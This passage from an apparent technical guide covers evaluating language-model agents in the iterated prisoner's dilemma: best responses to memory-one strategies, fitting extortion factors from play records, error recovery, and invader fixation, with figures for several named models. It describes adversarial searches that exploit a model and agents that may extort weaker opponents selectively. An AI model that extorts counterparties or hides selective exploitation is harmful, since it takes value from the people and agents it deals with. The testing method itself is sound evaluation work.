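| 0% | 100% | 3.00 | Spread, slowly at first |
| 0% | 94.2% | 2.94 | Die out |
| 5.8% | 100% | 3.06 | Spread |

More samples would narrow the range but could never show that a rate is exactly 0 or 1. A tester should report a case like this as undecided.

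### The most that any opponent can take

For a memory-one agent, the tester can calculate the most that any opponent could earn in a long game, whereas testing against a list of extortioners shows only what those extortioners would earn. The calculation needs to cover only memory-one opponents, because Press and Dyson showed that an opponent gains nothing by remembering more than the agent does.

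Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, derived a formula for an opponent's average payoff. It is one quadratic expression in the opponent's four cooperation probabilities divided by another, and neither contains the square of a single probability. If three of the probabilities stay fixed, the average therefore depends on the fourth, p, as

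(A + Bp)/(C + Dp),

where A, B, C and D don't depend on p. As p goes from 0 to 1, a fraction like this only rises, only falls or stays level, so the opponent can move p to one end without losing anything. Doing the same for all four probabilities leaves 16 candidates, from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1). The tester calculates each candidate's average with the Markov chain method and takes the highest. Against agents such as grim trigger, where the opening can decide the whole game, the tester also has to try both opening moves.

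GPT-4o Mini shows why this test is stricter. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 67.2% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 18.3% of the time after its opponent defected. If those two rates fully described its strategy, the best response would be to alternate between cooperation and defection.

| Opponent | Opponent's average | GPT-4o Mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates | 2.12 | 2.48 |
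| Always cooperates | 2.02 | 3.66 |
| Extorts, chi = 3 | 1.80 | 1.27 |
| Always defects | 1.73 | 0.82 |

A tester who tried only the last three opponents would conclude that cooperating with this model gives an opponent the highest score. In the table, the highest-scoring opponent and the most harmful one are different. The alternating player scores lower than GPT-4o Mini.

If the same exploiter has to face several agents, or one agent under several prompts, its best response may no longer be one of the 16 candidates. Glynatsi and Knight searched numerically for the best memory-one reply to each of 1,000 random pairs of opponents. Some were close to zero-determinant strategies, but many were not. Against another 152 pairs, a player that also remembered its opponent's first two moves always did at least as well as the best memory-one player, probably because it could work out which of the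 two opponents it was facing.

### Agents that remember more

The calculation can fail badly if the agent remembers more rounds than the tester assumed. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row. If the tester shows it only one previous round, it always cooperates, so the tester would infer "always cooperate" and predict that a constant defector earns 5 points per round. In a real match, the constant defector soon earns only 1 point per round. The best strategy against tit-for-two-tats is to defect every second round, which never provokes retaliation and averages 4 points per round.

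If an agent uses two rounds of history, the tester has to consider opponents that use two rounds as well. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) explain in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that this is difficult because the number of deterministic strategies rises from 16 with one round of memory to 65,536 (2^16) with two. Standard optimisation methods can find the best one without trying them all, but the number of histories still quadruples with each extra round and exceeds a million at ten rounds.

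Agents that respond only to the other player's moves are easier to test. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that the tester always has a best response to such an agent that never randomises and depends only on the tester's own recent moves. The tester therefore has to try at most 16 strategies against an agent that looks back two rounds, and at most 256 against one that looks back three. In the donation game, to check whether a two-round agent that never defects first is a partner, it is enough to play it against one opponent that always defects and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. With the usual payoffs, the tester needs a few more opponents.

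A language model that reads the whole record may fit none of these classes. If so, the calculated maximum is a prediction to check in live play, and the actual maximum could be higher.

### How many rounds a live match needs

Fixed scripts are the best opponents for this check because, as Affonso notes, every model then faces the same behaviour. The Axelrod software library supplies many of the scripts, and *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* shows how to add errors and random endings in a few lines of code. If the agent's live scores differ from the calculated ones by more than chance would explain, the agent is probably using more of the record.

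An extortioner's ratio takes many rounds to become visible. Suppose the agent always cooperates with a chi = 3 extortioner. The extortioner's gain above mutual defection should be three times the agent's, but the extortioner's moves are random, so the ratio varies between matches. The table gives the approximate range that contains the ratio in 95% of matches.

| Rounds | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) |
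|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 to 8.5 | 2.0 to 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 to 3.9 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

Many shorter matches can replace one long one, but repeating them doesn't remove the effect of the opening move, which is large in ten-round matches. It is better to end matches at random and use the extortioner that Ichinose and Masuda adjusted for random endings. The highest stopping probability that allows extortion, one half with the usual payoffs, is also the highest at which tit-for-tat and grim trigger can resist always defect.

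If the agent refuses to cooperate, both gains are close to zero and their ratio means little. The two averages are more informative.

### Recognising extortion in a record of play

An agent that resists extortion may still extort others. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed a way to detect this from the moves alone. It works as follows:

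1. Count how often the player cooperated after each outcome, which gives estimates of p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD).
2. Write down p(CC) − 1, p(CD) − 1, p(DC) and p(DD). For an exact extortioner, each of these equals alpha times its own gain above P in that outcome plus beta times the opponent's gain, with the same alpha and beta throughout.
3. Choose the alpha and beta that fit best. The fitted extortion factor, chi, is −beta/alpha.
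4. Add up the squares of the remaining differences. A large total means that the player is not an extortioner.

For the usual payoffs, let

A = 2[p(CC) − 1] − [p(CD) − 1] + 4p(DC) and B = 2[p(CC) − 1] + 4[p(CD) − 1] − p(DC).

Then chi = −(4A + 21B)/(21A + 4B).

Knight and colleagues give a 20-round example in which Extort-2, whose true strategy is (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), plays against an opponent that alternates. The observed frequencies are 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4, which don't match any exactly extortionate strategy. But with A = 2.3 and B = −3.575, the fitted chi is 1.94, close to the true value of 2, and the squared error is 0.04. The next table shows the same fit for always defect and for the one-round strategies of the five language models.

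| Strategy | Fitted chi | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Extort-2, from 20 rounds | 1.94 | 0.04 |
| Always defect | −2.89 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.1 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 1.05 |

Identifying an extortioner takes both columns. Always defect has a small error but a negative chi, so it isn't an extortioner. GPT-4o has a very large chi but a much larger error than Extort-2. Knight and colleagues leave the cut-off for the error to the tester, but a simpler check here is whether a model ever defects after mutual cooperation. A true extortioner sometimes does, and none of the five models did under the neutral prompt.

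The method can miss extortion if some outcomes never occur. Against an opponent that always cooperates, Extort-2 never reaches CD or DD. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate, which is 75% here. The fit would then give a chi of 1.2 and an error of 0.58, so Extort-2 would look harmless against the opponent it can exploit most easily. They also suggest adding noise, because errors make every outcome occur.

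In a tournament with 204 strategies, those that won the most matches tended to extort, but often ended up in mutual defection. Extort-2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but came 200th in points. The highest scorers, which were trained by computer to maximise points, didn't extort one another but did extort many of the weaker strategies. A tester should therefore fit the agent's play against each opponent separately, and include some weak opponents, because an average over all opponents could hide selective extortion.

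### Errors and adversaries

The most direct test of recovery is to let two copies of the agent cooperate for several rounds, change one move to a defection, and count the rounds and points lost before both cooperate again. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites evidence that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models. In its own experiments, the model sees only the last ten rounds. An agent with such a limited window may seem to forgive a defection only because it is no longer in the window, so the test should use the same window as deployment. The test should also run with and without a warning that mistakes can happen, because such a warning was enough to make GPT-4 resume cooperation.

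The tester should then repeat the main matches with random errors. If each move flips with probability e, a cooperation probability of p becomes e + (1 − 2e)p, and the earlier payoff calculations still work. Error rates up to 10% are common in the research. Higher rates make results hard to interpret, because too many moves are the opposite of what the player chose.

The adversary comes next because it can search for exploits that depend on long histories or conversation. Piche and colleagues used such a search to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, but it failed against their own reciprocal model. They call the second result empirical evidence rather than a worst-case guarantee, since a longer or better search might succeed.

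An adversary's failure to exploit the agent is more convincing if the same adversary has already succeeded against another player. The tester can train the adversary against a scripted memory-one player with a known best response and check that it finds that response. The report should give the number of training steps and the number of separate runs. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, the adversary also has to try to shape what the agent learns.

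The search should also cover richer games. Piche and colleagues found that simple prompts could make an untrained model play much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in their two dividing games.

### Rare invaders

For the population test, the tester measures three kinds of match, with errors included: the agent against a copy of itself, the agent against the invader, and the invader against a copy of itself. The fixation formula then gives the invader's chance of taking over. The tester should add the best exploit from the search to the invaders suggested earlier: defectors, extortioners, and unconditional cooperators followed by defectors.

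As an invader spreads, it plays more matches against its own copies, so the strategy that best exploits the agent may not be the best one for invading. Glynatsi and Knight therefore had an invader recalculate its best strategy each time the population changed, taking matches against its copies into account. This raised its chance of taking over by an average of 4%, and by 25% in some cases, compared with an invader that kept its original strategy. Pal and colleagues describe another way to generate invaders, from a study by Suzuki and Arita, in which a language model rewrote short personality descriptions to make them more or less cooperative.

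Claude's borderline strategy shows why the fixation probability needs its own calculation. In a population of 100, a single defector has about a 4.1% chance of taking over if Claude's strategy is exactly Forgiver, compared with 1% for a neutral invader. If Claude really cooperates only 94.2% of the time after mutual defection, a lone defector earns about 1% less than the residents. But it still has a 2.9% chance of taking over, because once there happen to be eight defectors, they earn more than the residents.

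### Four results to report separately

| Result | Compare with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter's average payoff | R, the payoff for mutual cooperation | Does exploiting the agent pay? |
| Agent's own average payoff | Its average with a copy of itself | How much does the victim lose? |
| Rounds and points lost after one error | Other agents under the same conditions | Does cooperation recover? |
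| Invader's fixation probability | 1/N, along with payoffs at each share | Can exploiters spread? |

A single combined score would hide conflicts between these results. GPT-4o's one-round strategy resists extortion better than Llama's but recovers worse from mistakes, so their ranking would depend on the weights the tester chose. Including the points the agent earns against the extortioner would also reward unconditional cooperation.

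Strategies can rank differently in different settings, even on the same measure. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* analysed thousands of tournaments drawn from 195 strategies and found no strategy that did well in every type of tournament. One strategy ranked highest in standard tournaments, another in those with errors, and a third in those with random endings. A company whose agent deals with the same supplier for years may care most about how well it recovers from mistakes, while a company whose agent mostly meets strangers may care more about how much an exploiter can take from it.
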